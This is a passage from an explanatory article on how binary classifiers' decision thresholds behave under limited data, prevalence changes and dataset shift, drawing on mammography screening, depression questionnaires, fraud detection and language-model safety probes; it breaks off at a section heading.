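# Classifier performance across decision thresholds when data change

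## Scores, thresholds and what can change after a model is built

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as cancer and no cancer, or harmful and harmless requests. Many classifiers first give each case a score, which is higher when the case looks more like the class of interest, called the positive class. They then flag a case as positive if its score is at or above a decision threshold. Developers can compare models over a whole range of thresholds, or only at the one threshold that did best on the data they have. The two comparisons can lead developers to choose different models, and the difference matters most when later data do not resemble the existing data.

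Google's AI system for breast screening gives each mammogram a cancer score and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score is above a threshold. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran the system at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, without letting it influence anyone's care. They had set the threshold using data from around 2016. After about two weeks, the system was flagging 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system still ranked cancers above healthy cases as well as before, with an AUC (the usual measure of ranking) of 0.98 in both the old and new data. The team moved to a stricter threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

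Safeguards on language models work in the same way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and scores each prompt for signs of a cyberattack. A score above the threshold can trigger a countermeasure in place of the normal answer. The Google DeepMind team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of false alarms and misses on one set of prompts. They then tested the probe on prompts chosen to differ from that set, including much longer ones and attempts to evade the safeguards.

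In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue for choosing a model that performs well across many thresholds rather than the best one at a single tuned threshold, because people who select a model often do not know exactly what threshold its users will need. But when they surveyed 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024, the most common metric at two of the three was accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, which measures performance at a single threshold and treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Good performance across many thresholds does not help a hospital that will only ever use one. Where the threshold is already known and each case can be decided separately, Flores and colleagues recommend a measure taken at that threshold.

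### The basic quantities

A classifier's operating point is its true positive rate and false positive rate at a given threshold on a given population. The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of actual positives that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it flags, and specificity is one minus this rate.

Neither rate gives the chance that a flagged case is really positive. That chance is the precision, or positive predictive value, and it depends on prevalence, the share of positives in the population. Writing π for prevalence, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

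precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

A classifier can have a high true positive rate and low precision on the same data. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, tested a commercial model that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. They ran it on 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme, including 737 with cancers found at screening. With a threshold of 10, the older version of the model flags 11,963 examinations, including 642 of the 737 with cancers. Its true positive rate is 87.1% and its false positive rate is about 9.7% (counting cancers that surfaced between screenings as negatives). Its precision is only 5.4%, because examinations without a screen-detected cancer outnumber those with one by almost 160 to one.

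Lowering the threshold can only add flagged cases, so the true positive rate and the false positive rate each rise or stay level. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from wartime radar) plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The curve passes close to the top left corner when a model can catch most positives with few false alarms. One model dominates another when its ROC curve lies on or above the other's everywhere. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half. A model that scores at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

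Some models produce scores that users read as probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between these scores and actual outcomes. For example, about 20% of cases that score 0.2 should turn out positive. A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX reached an AUC of 0.91 on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but doctors who trusted the new numbers would advise against advanced surgery even for the women at highest risk.

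The choice of threshold reflects how harmful each kind of error is judged to be. Van Calster and colleagues note that doctors often use a threshold of 10% for ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated properly. In general, if the scores are calibrated and each kind of error does a fixed amount of harm, the threshold that minimises expected harm is the harm of a false positive divided by the sum of the harms of a false positive and a false negative. If a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive, this gives 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Clinicians from different countries did not agree on a threshold for ADNEX and proposed values from 5% to 40%.

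Prevalence and error costs together form the operating condition, the circumstances under which someone uses a classifier. They combine with the operating point to give the expected cost per case:

expected cost = π × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

### An example with two normal distributions

A simple artificial model makes these quantities easy to compute. Suppose that the scores of negatives follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the scores of positives a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The two bell curves overlap, and no threshold separates the classes cleanly. At a threshold of 1, halfway between the means, the true positive rate is 84.1% and the false positive rate is 15.9%. Other thresholds trade one kind of error for the other:

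| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 25.2% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 37.1% |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 53.5% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 70.9% |

The AUC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. The difference between their scores has a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 2, so the AUC is Φ(2/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is about 0.92, close to the AUC for ADNEX.

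The scores in this example can be converted to probabilities. At a prevalence of 50%, a case with score s is positive with probability 1/(1 + e^(2 − 2s)). A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 12%, a score of 1 to 50% and a score of 2 to 88%. The conversion keeps the cases in the same order, so it does not change the ROC curve.

### Three meanings of "performs well across thresholds"

People who praise a model for doing well across thresholds may mean any of three separate properties: a high ROC curve, a plateau, or a low average loss.

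A high ROC curve means that the model has a high true positive rate at any false positive rate the user can tolerate. If one model's curve lies above another's throughout, that model is the better choice for anyone who can set the threshold freely, but often the curves cross. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett compare three classifiers under three limits on the false positive rate and find that a different one is best under each. A developer who commits to one of them may therefore have the wrong classifier if the limit changes. Their remedy uses the convex hull of the curves to keep every classifier that could be best under some condition.

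The ROC curve depends only on how the scores rank the cases. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (Roberts, Hazan and colleagues, 2023) points out that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the curve unchanged. Two models can therefore have the same curve but very different score distributions, and the curve alone does not show how much damage a slightly wrong threshold would do.

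A plateau is a range of thresholds over which a model's error rates or costs barely change. Adding 3 to every score of 1 or more in the two-normal model creates one. The cases stay in the same order, so the ROC curve and the AUC don't change. But no case now scores between 1 and 4, so every threshold from 1 to 4 gives a true positive rate of 84.1% and a false positive rate of 15.9%. Setting the threshold at 2 instead of 1 by mistake wouldn't change either rate, whereas on the original scale it would cut the true positive rate to 50%. A model with a poor ROC curve can also have a plateau. If a model scores each case 0 or 10 by coin toss, its error rates are the same at every threshold between those scores, but its AUC is 0.5.

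Whether a range of thresholds counts as a plateau can depend on the measure used. In the original two-normal example, with equal numbers of positives and negatives and equal error costs, raising the threshold from 1 to 1.25 increases the overall error rate only from 15.9% to 16.6%, but the share of positives missed rises from 15.9% to 22.7%. Fewer false alarms offset most of the extra misses, so a clinic that tracked only the overall error rate could overlook a sizeable rise in missed disease.

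A low average loss depends on both the model and the rule for choosing its threshold. Here the user resets the threshold for each operating condition, and the average covers the conditions that might arise. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) argue in *Threshold Choice Methods* that a model has no expected loss until someone states how its users will set the threshold.

Their opening example compares two models on the same data. Model A ranks cases better, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.67 for model B. They then average each model's loss over a uniform range of relative error costs. If users read the scores as probabilities and set the threshold to match the costs, model B has the lower loss, 0.231 against 0.328. If users ignore the score values and flag a fraction of cases that matches the relative cost of a miss, model A has the lower loss, 0.188 against 0.248. If the threshold stays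 at 0.5 for all costs, model B again has the lower loss, 0.375 against 0.510. In this example, which model is better across conditions depends on how users choose the threshold.

The two-normal example shows that scores with the same ROC curve can lead to very different losses. Suppose the scores are converted to probabilities at 50% prevalence, and the losses from a false positive and a false negative always add up to 2. If the false positive's share of that total varies uniformly between 0 and 1, and the threshold always equals that share, the average loss per case is about 0.11. Dividing every probability by 100, as Van Calster and colleagues did with ADNEX, leaves the curve unchanged. But the same rule then flags almost nobody, and the average loss rises to about 0.49, compared with 0.50 for never flagging anyone.

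Low average loss also does not imply a plateau. The calibrated version of the example does well when users reset the threshold for each condition, but at equal costs, raising the threshold from 50% to 88% increases its error rate from 15.9% to 26.1%. It suits an organisation that knows its costs and will adjust the threshold to match them. The version with the gap is more useful to an organisation that expects to set a threshold only once, and roughly.

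### What can change

A change in costs alters what users want from a classifier but not the cases it classifies. Other changes affect the data, and researchers usually describe them by what happens to the inputs, the labels and the relationship between the two, though terms vary between papers.

In label shift, prevalence changes but the cases within each class look the same as before. During an influenza season, a larger share of a clinic's patients have influenza, but those who have it show much the same symptoms as influenza patients did in the summer. The probability of disease given the symptoms therefore rises. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists the probability of the label given the input among the things that differ under label shift. In the two-normal example, with both bell curves unchanged, a case that scores 1 has a 50% chance of being positive when prevalence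 is 50% and a 10% chance when prevalence is 10%.

Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a standard example, a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but the images differ in brightness and contrast from the training images. According to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024), a common cause in medicine is a different make of scanner or a different imaging protocol.

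Score shift is a change in the distribution of a model's scores that leaves their ranking of cases intact or nearly so. A change in the inputs can cause it. In *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) tested a model that warns people with type 1 diabetes of low blood sugar in the coming hour. When they simulated a fault that made every glucose reading 20 mg/dL too high, the AUC did not drop notably, but the model caught markedly fewer episodes at a fixed threshold. They classify this case as concept drift, since a given reading now corresponds to a different true glucose level. Differences in imaging equipment can have a similar effect. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found that the same AI in a Swiss screening programme gave a median score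 of 10 to mammograms from one manufacturer's machine and 3 to those from another's. In the experiments in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, the models' AUC carried over to new sites, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity at a preset threshold varied substantially.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, beyond what a change in prevalence alone would cause. Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of certain hazy patches on chest X-rays, which a radiologist might have correctly labelled as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

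Holzinger and Colletti (2026) observe in *Drift Happens* that these changes seldom come one at a time. The London screening study had several at once. Kelly and colleagues point to the eight years between their tuning data and the data they met in use, during which the clinics brought in newer mammography machines and the human readers came to recall fewer healthy women. Even within the trial, the share of women with cancer was higher after the threshold changed than before.

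## Thresholds chosen from limited data

A threshold tuned on one sample often performs worse on the next, even when both come from the same population. This happens because the developer measures performance on a validation sample (labeled cases that the model did not train on) at every possible threshold and keeps the threshold with the best result. That result reflects both the model and chance variation in the sample, and the effect of chance does not carry over to new cases.

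### Searching for the best threshold

The threshold is often chosen to maximise the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or TPR − FPR. The index is 0 for a classifier that flags cases at random and 1 for a perfect one. Thiele and Hirschfeld (2020), in *cutpointr*, describe maximising it in the sample as the most widely used method. The same threshold minimises the balanced error, which is the average of the false positive rate and the share of positives missed, so the two rates have equal weight at any prevalence. In the Norwegian screening data, where negatives outnumber cancers by almost 160 to one, this means treating a missed cancer as almost 160 times as bad as a false alarm.

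Another common measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. With TP, FP and FN as the numbers of true positives, false positives and missed positives:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 ignores true negatives, which makes it popular when positives are rare. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that if the scores are calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the model can reach. To maximise F1, a model whose best F1 is 0.6 should therefore flag every case with a probability of at least 30%, regardless of how harmful each kind of error is.

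In a small sample, a single case can determine which threshold looks best. Suppose a developer draws five negatives and five positives from the two-normal example. The negatives score −0.6, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.7, and the positives score 1.2, 1.8, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.1. A threshold of 1.2 catches all five positives and flags one negative, for a Youden index of 0.8. A threshold of 1.8 catches four positives and flags no negatives, which also gives 0.8. In the whole population, the Youden index is 0.67 at a threshold of 1.2 and 0.54 at 1.8, and the maximum at any threshold is 0.68. An eleventh case with a score of 1.5 would break the tie in favour of 1.2 if it were positive and 1.8 if it were negative.

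The upward bias does not depend on this example. At any threshold fixed in advance, the sample's Youden index is correct on average. But the highest index in the sample is never lower than the sample's index at the truly best threshold, and it is sometimes higher, so on average it overstates the best performance possible. The true performance of the chosen threshold, meanwhile, can only equal or fall short of that best. If Ĵ is the index in the sample, J the index in the population, t* the best threshold and t̂ the chosen one, then on average:

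Ĵ(t̂) ≥ J(t*) ≥ J(t̂)

The gap between the two ends is the optimism of the tuned threshold.

Thresholds chosen to maximize F1 on a limited sample are especially unreliable when positives are rare. Lipton and colleagues consider a model whose scores are unrelated to the labels. The best policy under F1 is then to flag every case, which at 1% prevalence gives an F1 of about 0.02. In a sample of 5,000 cases with 50 positives, the top-scoring case has a 1% chance of being positive. If it is, flagging only that case gives an F1 of 0.04, so a search for the highest F1 ranks that threshold above flagging every case, even though it misses 49 of the 50 positives. By Lipton and colleagues' formula, this risk persists at 1% prevalence until the sample reaches about 10,000 cases.

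### How much tuning overstates performance

In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) pooled 100 studies of a questionnaire that scores each person from 0 to 27. They treated the 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression, as a complete population. They drew 1,000 random samples from it at each of four sizes and picked the threshold with the highest Youden index in each sample.

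The best threshold in the population was 8. Samples of 100 people gave thresholds anywhere from 2 to 21, and only 17% of them gave 8. With 1,000 people the range narrowed to between 5 and 11, and 33% gave 8. The table shows by how many percentage points the samples overstated accuracy on average, compared with the population's accuracy at a threshold of 8:

| People per sample | Sensitivity, tuned threshold | Specificity, tuned threshold | Sensitivity, threshold fixed at 8 |
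|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

Sensitivity is affected more because a sample of 100 contains only about ten people with depression. Fixing the threshold in advance removed almost all the bias. Levis and colleagues could fix it at the best value only because they had data on the whole population. A developer who fixes a threshold in advance also gets an unbiased estimate of its performance, but may choose a poor threshold.

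Samples this small are normal in the field. The 100 original studies had a median of 194 participants and 28 cases of depression. Levis and colleagues show that chance alone can produce different best thresholds, though researchers who find such differences often conclude that each group of patients needs its own threshold.

The optimism can be small when samples are larger and conditions are common. In *CARE-X* (2026), the developers of an AI system that reads radiographs first set its thresholds on the same 1,047 images they used to evaluate it, then repeated the work with separate images for tuning and testing. Sensitivity and specificity changed by at most 3.8 percentage points, and the largest change was for the rarest of the four findings they checked. The developers call the effect negligible, but they left out misplaced tubes and lines, the finding most exposed to it, because only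 38 images showed any.

### Thresholds in ten years of mammography studies

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, reviewed 26 studies. Nine of them gave enough data to rebuild a full table of correct and incorrect decisions, covering 5,550 cancers in all. These nine studies set their thresholds in three different ways:

| How the study set its threshold | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
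|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the specificity of human readers | 3 | 58.9–67.0% | 96.6–97.9% |
| Used a cut-off recommended by the vendor or built into the model | 4 | 67.0–93.0% | 76.3–93.0% |
| Maximised the Youden index on its own evaluation data | 2 | 72.4–72.8% | 88.3–92.9% |

Of the nine studies, the two that tuned on their own evaluation data are Kizildag Yirgin and colleagues (2022), with 110 cancers, and Seker and colleagues (2024), with 105. Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that both overstate their accuracy. The size of the error is hard to see in the results, because their Youden indices, 0.61 and 0.65, fall in the middle of the range for all nine studies (0.48 to 0.69). In the depression samples of 1,000 people, which also had about 100 positives, the sensitivity estimate was about two points too high. Differences between systems and populations would easily hide an error of that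 size in the mammography studies.

The choice of threshold had a more visible effect on the spread of results. Across the nine studies, sensitivity and specificity had a correlation of −0.75 on the logit scale, which stretches out values near 0% and 100%. Studies that caught more cancers also tended to raise more false alarms, which is what we would expect if they used different points along similar ROC curves. The review's summary figures, a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%, therefore average over thresholds that served different purposes, as Ciurescu and colleagues point out.

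### Why a plateau makes a misplaced threshold cheap

How much a misplaced threshold costs depends on the shape of the loss near its minimum. Let L(t) be the expected loss at threshold t, with its lowest value at t*. At the minimum the slope is zero, so for a small error d:

L(t* + d) ≈ L(t*) + L''(t*)d²/2

The second derivative L'' measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. Where the loss is nearly flat, L'' is close to zero, and a threshold can be far from the best value while increasing the loss only slightly.

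In the two-normal example, with balanced error as the loss, the best threshold is the midpoint between the means. Moving it by 0.5 in either direction raises the balanced error from 15.9% to 18.8%. If the positives have a mean of 4 instead of 2, the same shift raises it from 2.3% to 3.7%. When the positive mean is m, the curvature at the midpoint is (m/2)φ(m/2), where φ is the standard normal density. This is 0.242 for a mean of 2 and 0.108 for a mean of 4, so the approximation predicts increases of 3.0 and 1.3 percentage points, close to the actual 2.9 and 1.4. The better model's error rises by fewer percentage points but by a larger proportion, 60% compared with 18%.

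A poor model can have an even flatter loss. With a positive mean of 0.5, the curvature is 0.097, but the lowest possible balanced error is 40%.

When performance is nearly flat across thresholds, the best threshold is also harder to locate, because chance differences in the sample can determine which one scores highest. *Beyond Modified Transudates* tested an index for diagnosing feline infectious peritonitis, a viral disease of cats. The preset threshold of 7.54 and the tuned threshold of 6.30 gave identical sensitivity and specificity. When the researchers resampled their data 3,000 times, the middle 95% of best thresholds ran from 3.62 to 17.42, while the AUC stayed between 0.924 and 0.990. The AUC is steadier because it uses the ranking of all the cases and does not depend on which threshold is selected as best.

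Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, found a similar plateau in credit card fraud data with 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions. Over five splits of the data, the tuned threshold for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) averaged 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The average F1 was 0.859 with the tuned thresholds and 0.861 with the default of 0.5.

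The tuned measure can stay nearly flat across a range of thresholds while the balance between the two kinds of error shifts, as with the overall error rate in the two-normal example. In *StutterStigma-TR* (2026), researchers trained a classifier for stigmatising posts about stuttering 20 times, changing only the random seed. The tuned threshold averaged 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.23. Tuning barely affected macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 values, and mainly traded missed posts against false alarms.

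The error in a threshold found by trying every value typically shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as many cases only halve it. The extra loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls to about a quarter. *Semiparametric Inference of the Youden Index and the Optimal Cutoff Point* (2020) proves that the error shrinks faster if the developer assumes a mathematical form for the ratio between the two classes' score distributions. But if that assumption is wrong, the threshold will be wrong even with unlimited data.

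Another approach is to accept that several thresholds perform almost equally well and choose among them. In *Discriminative Cut-Offs, Concurrent Criterion Validity, and Test–Retest Reliability*, the developers of a vaccine hesitancy scale listed every threshold with a Youden index within 0.01 of the best. They then chose the lowest of these that kept specificity at 75% or more in most of their samples. This let them take into account which errors mattered more to them.

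### Separate data, cross-validation and the bootstrap

The simplest way to get an unbiased measurement is to use separate data for training the model, tuning the threshold and measuring the result, so that the test cases play no part in choosing the threshold. This requires more labelled cases, a requirement that is hardest to meet when positives are rare. The tuned threshold can still be poor if the tuning set is small.

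Musayev used this design on 45 classification tasks, 30 of them artificial, with four types of model. Compared with a threshold of 0.5, tuning raised F1 on the test data by 0.059 on average. It helped in 138 of 180 combinations of task and model and hurt in 31. The gain peaked at 0.120 with 15 to 40 negatives per positive and fell to 0.045 beyond 100, where Musayev suggests that the tuning sets had too few positives to set the threshold reliably. With fewer than five negatives per positive, tuning slightly reduced F1. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of tuning because 0.5 is a poor baseline. The best F1 threshold for calibrated scores is half the best F1, so 0.5 is usually too high.

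Choosing a threshold from a few labelled items can improve on a bad default, but not reliably. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a detector of AI alignment failures on 31 benchmarks. Using ten labelled items per benchmark to choose the threshold recovered most of the performance lost by using the default instead of the best threshold. But a threshold tuned by cross-validation failed on 10 of the 31 benchmarks, and on some of these it did no better than flagging every item.

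Cross-validation makes fuller use of scarce data. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer splits the data into five parts, trains on four and scores the fifth, and repeats this until every case has a score from a model that did not train on it. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, does this by default when tuning a threshold, and its guide *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* warns against ever training a model and tuning its threshold on the same data. The method requires training five models to produce the scores, and the final model is not one of them, so its own scores may run higher or lower. The swings between seeds in the stuttering study show how much retraining can move the best threshold.

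Cross-validation does not remove the bias from searching for a threshold if the developer reports the result on the same scores used to choose it. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) used cross-validated scores for 400 prompts to choose the threshold that saved the most computing while retaining at least 98% of accuracy. The paper acknowledges that the retention it reports is slightly optimistic, by an amount that cannot be determined from 400 prompts. Adding an outer round of cross-validation and repeating the whole search inside each training portion would remove this bias, but would multiply the computing again.

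The bootstrap estimates how much the chosen threshold might vary. The developer draws many new samples from the data with replacement, each as large as the original, and repeats the search on each one. The spread of the resulting thresholds gives an interval, and their average is a more stable choice than the threshold from any single search. Thiele and Hirschfeld's software offers this averaging, as well as methods that smooth the curve of performance against threshold before choosing its maximum. In their simulations, averaging and one of the smoothing methods worked better than the plain search or a simpler smoothing method. To estimate performance as well, the software runs one bootstrap inside another, so 200 outer and 200 inner samples would take 40,000 searches. Resampling cannot add kinds of positives that were missing from the original sample.

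### Keeping false positives under a limit

Many users want the false positive rate to stay below a fixed limit. With 1,000 negatives and a target of 1%, a developer sets the threshold so that about ten negatives score above it. The other 990 have little effect on its exact position. Ten false positives in 1,000 give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8% for the true rate. For a safeguard that screens a million harmless requests a day, that is 5,000 to 18,000 false alarms daily.

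At a target false positive rate of 0.1%, just one of the 1,000 negatives determines the threshold, and the interval extends to almost 0.6%. Matching the relative precision of the 1% case takes 10,000 negatives. With 100,000, about 100 lie above the threshold and the interval runs from 0.08% to 0.12%. Its width shrinks with the square root of the number of negatives. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the same rate for thresholds used to decide when a model should abstain.

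A threshold that just meets the limit on the sample will often break it on new data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this with the same two normal distributions used here. They drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 cases and each time took the lowest threshold that kept the sample's false positive rate within 5%. About half of these thresholds had a true rate above 5%, because the sample rate was only about right on average. Five-fold cross-validation did no better, because it corrects for testing a model on its own training data, and there was no model to train here.

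Limits on other measures can also fail to hold on new data. *Exact Reformulation and Optimization for Direct Metric Optimization in Binary Imbalanced Classification* (2025) tuned thresholds on validation data to keep precision above a minimum. The method met that minimum on the test data in 4 of 12 tasks, and in 10 when a shortfall of 1% was allowed.

Tong and colleagues' remedy is to leave a margin based on the number of negatives held out from training. If the limit is α and the acceptable chance of breaking it is δ, their rule lets m of the n held-out negatives score above the threshold only if

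P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ m) ≤ δ

With 1,000 held-out negatives, a limit α of 1% and δ = 5%, the threshold can allow m = 4 false positives among them, whereas a 1% rate in the sample would allow ten. Even m = 0 requires at least log δ / log(1 − α) held-out negatives, which is 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for 0.1%. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that this minimum does not apply to the training data. The software package *HNPclassifier* (2026) extends the method to several ordered classes. The guarantee holds only while new negatives resemble the held-out ones.

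The margin reduces the number of true positives. In the two-normal example, a threshold with a false positive rate of exactly 1% catches 37% of positives. With 1,000 negatives, Tong and colleagues' rule gives an average false positive rate of about 0.5%, and the model catches only 28% of positives. With 10,000 negatives, the average rate can be much closer to 1%, and the model catches about 35%.

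## Changes in prevalence and in the cost of errors

Even a threshold tuned on unlimited data suits only one combination of prevalence and error costs. If positives become rarer, or false alarms become more harmful compared with misses, the best threshold rises, even if the model ranks cases as well as before.

### From error costs to a probability threshold

Suppose a case has probability p of being positive, a false alarm costs c_FP and a miss costs c_FN. Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, because it does harm only if the case is negative. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is therefore the better choice, or at least as good, when

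(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

This rule gives the 10% threshold for ovarian tumours, where a miss counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If unnecessary operations became twice as harmful, the threshold would rise to 2/(2 + 9), or 18%, but no one could tell from the patients' data that it needed to change.

Correct decisions can also have costs and benefits. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general version of the rule that accounts for them, where c_FP is how much worse a false alarm is than correctly leaving a negative alone, and c_FN is how much worse a miss is than correctly flagging a positive.

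In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to refuse card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is at least 40%, a $100 payment at 15% and a $1,000 payment at 4%. It needs a model that works well over this wide range of thresholds, even if its customers never change. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) likewise gives each record its own threshold when costs vary between records.

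### Why the best threshold moves with prevalence

In the two-normal example with 10,000 cases, half of them positive, the best threshold is 1 when the two kinds of error have the same cost. About 121 positives and 121 negatives score between 0.95 and 1.05, so flagging the cases in this band prevents as many errors as it causes.

If prevalence falls to 5% while both bell curves stay the same, flagging the cases in the band would avoid about 12 misses but cause about 230 false alarms. The threshold should rise to about 2.47, where nearby positives and negatives are again equal in number.

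Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any prevalence and costs. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). If f₁ and f₀ are the densities of the scores among positives and negatives, then

odds of being positive at score s = π/(1 − π) × f₁(s)/f₀(s)

The ratio f₁(s)/f₀(s), called the likelihood ratio, is e^(2s − 2) in the two-normal example. A case is worth flagging once its odds reach c_FP/c_FN, so the best threshold is

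t* = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − π)/π × c_FP/c_FN]

At 50% prevalence and equal costs, the logarithm is zero and t* is 1. At 5% prevalence, with costs still equal, the expression in brackets is 19 and t* is 2.47. The threshold would also be 2.47 at 50% prevalence if false alarms were 19 times as costly as misses. If prevalence fell to 5% and misses were 19 times as costly as false alarms, the two effects would cancel and the best threshold would still be 1. The Youden index includes this cancellation, so the threshold that maximises it does not change under label shift.

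### From 50% to 5% prevalence

The table shows what happens to 10,000 cases at the new prevalence, with 500 positives and 9,500 negatives:

| | Threshold kept at 1 | Threshold moved to 2.47 | Nobody flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives caught | 421 | 159 | 0 |
| False alarms | 1,507 | 64 | 0 |
| Error rate | 15.9% | 4.05% | 5% |
| Precision | 21.8% | 71.4% | – |

At the old threshold, the error rate is the same 15.9% as it was at 50% prevalence, because the model misses 15.9% of positives and flags 15.9% of negatives. A user who tracked only the error rate would not notice that precision has fallen from 84.1% to 21.8%, or that the model now makes about three times as many errors as it would if it flagged nobody.

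Because the model ranks cases well, moving the threshold can cut its errors by three quarters without retraining. A weaker model, with a positive mean of 1.5 and an AUC of 0.86, would have an error rate of 4.75% with its threshold reset, far lower than the stronger model's rate at its old threshold. A model of this kind would need an AUC of about 0.993 to reach 4.05% with its threshold left midway between the means.

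The harm done by keeping an old threshold also depends on the relative costs of misses and false alarms, so a developer who knows only that prevalence has fallen cannot tell how urgent a new threshold is. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at 5% prevalence is 1.37, and keeping the threshold at 1 raises the total cost by only 11%. Flagging nobody would result in more than twice the total cost of using either threshold.

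### What label shift changes and what it leaves alone

Label shift changes prevalence but not the distribution of scores within each class. Because the true and false positive rates each depend on only one class, both stay the same at every threshold, so the ROC curve and AUC do not change. Researchers disagree about how often real changes in prevalence leave the scores within each class unaffected.

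When prevalence or the cost of errors changes, the best operating point moves along the ROC curve. Lines of equal cost drawn on the ROC plot (iso-performance lines) show this shift. In the example, the true positive rate at the best point falls from 84.1% to 31.8%, and the false positive rate falls from 15.9% to 0.7%. If the candidate models' curves cross, the best model may also change.

Accuracy depends on prevalence because it averages the results for the two classes in proportion to their size:

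accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) therefore warns against comparing accuracy between samples with different prevalence. Its example is predictions of death among intensive care patients. The difference in accuracy between African American and Caucasian patients came entirely from a difference in death rates. At equal death rates, the predictions were less accurate for African American patients. The sample was too small to support a general claim about the scoring system.

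Precision can change even more. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, used a detector that looks for sudden moves in the price of stock index futures to find economic announcements. They ran it on three sets of dates and checked the results against official calendars:

| Dates searched | Share with an announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting calendar | 100% | 100% |
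| First Friday of each month | 82% | 91.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 10.5% | 18.3% |

Someone who averaged the precision on the first two sets would expect 95.5% on the third. The precision formula gives 17.7%.

These sets differ by more than label shift, because the detector caught 90% of announcements in the first set and about two thirds in the others. Huang and colleagues used each set's true positive rate in the formula. Even a true positive rate of 90% would give a precision of only 23% on the third set, so most of the fall in precision comes from the lower prevalence combined with a false positive rate of about 36%. This false positive rate could not have been estimated from the first set, because it contained no negatives.

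At low prevalence, small differences in the false positive rate can change precision a lot. When Huang and colleagues simulated prices with events in 2% of windows, the same detector had a precision of 5.3%. Another detector, with a false positive rate of 0.27%, had a precision of 88.2%.

### Correcting probabilities for a new prevalence

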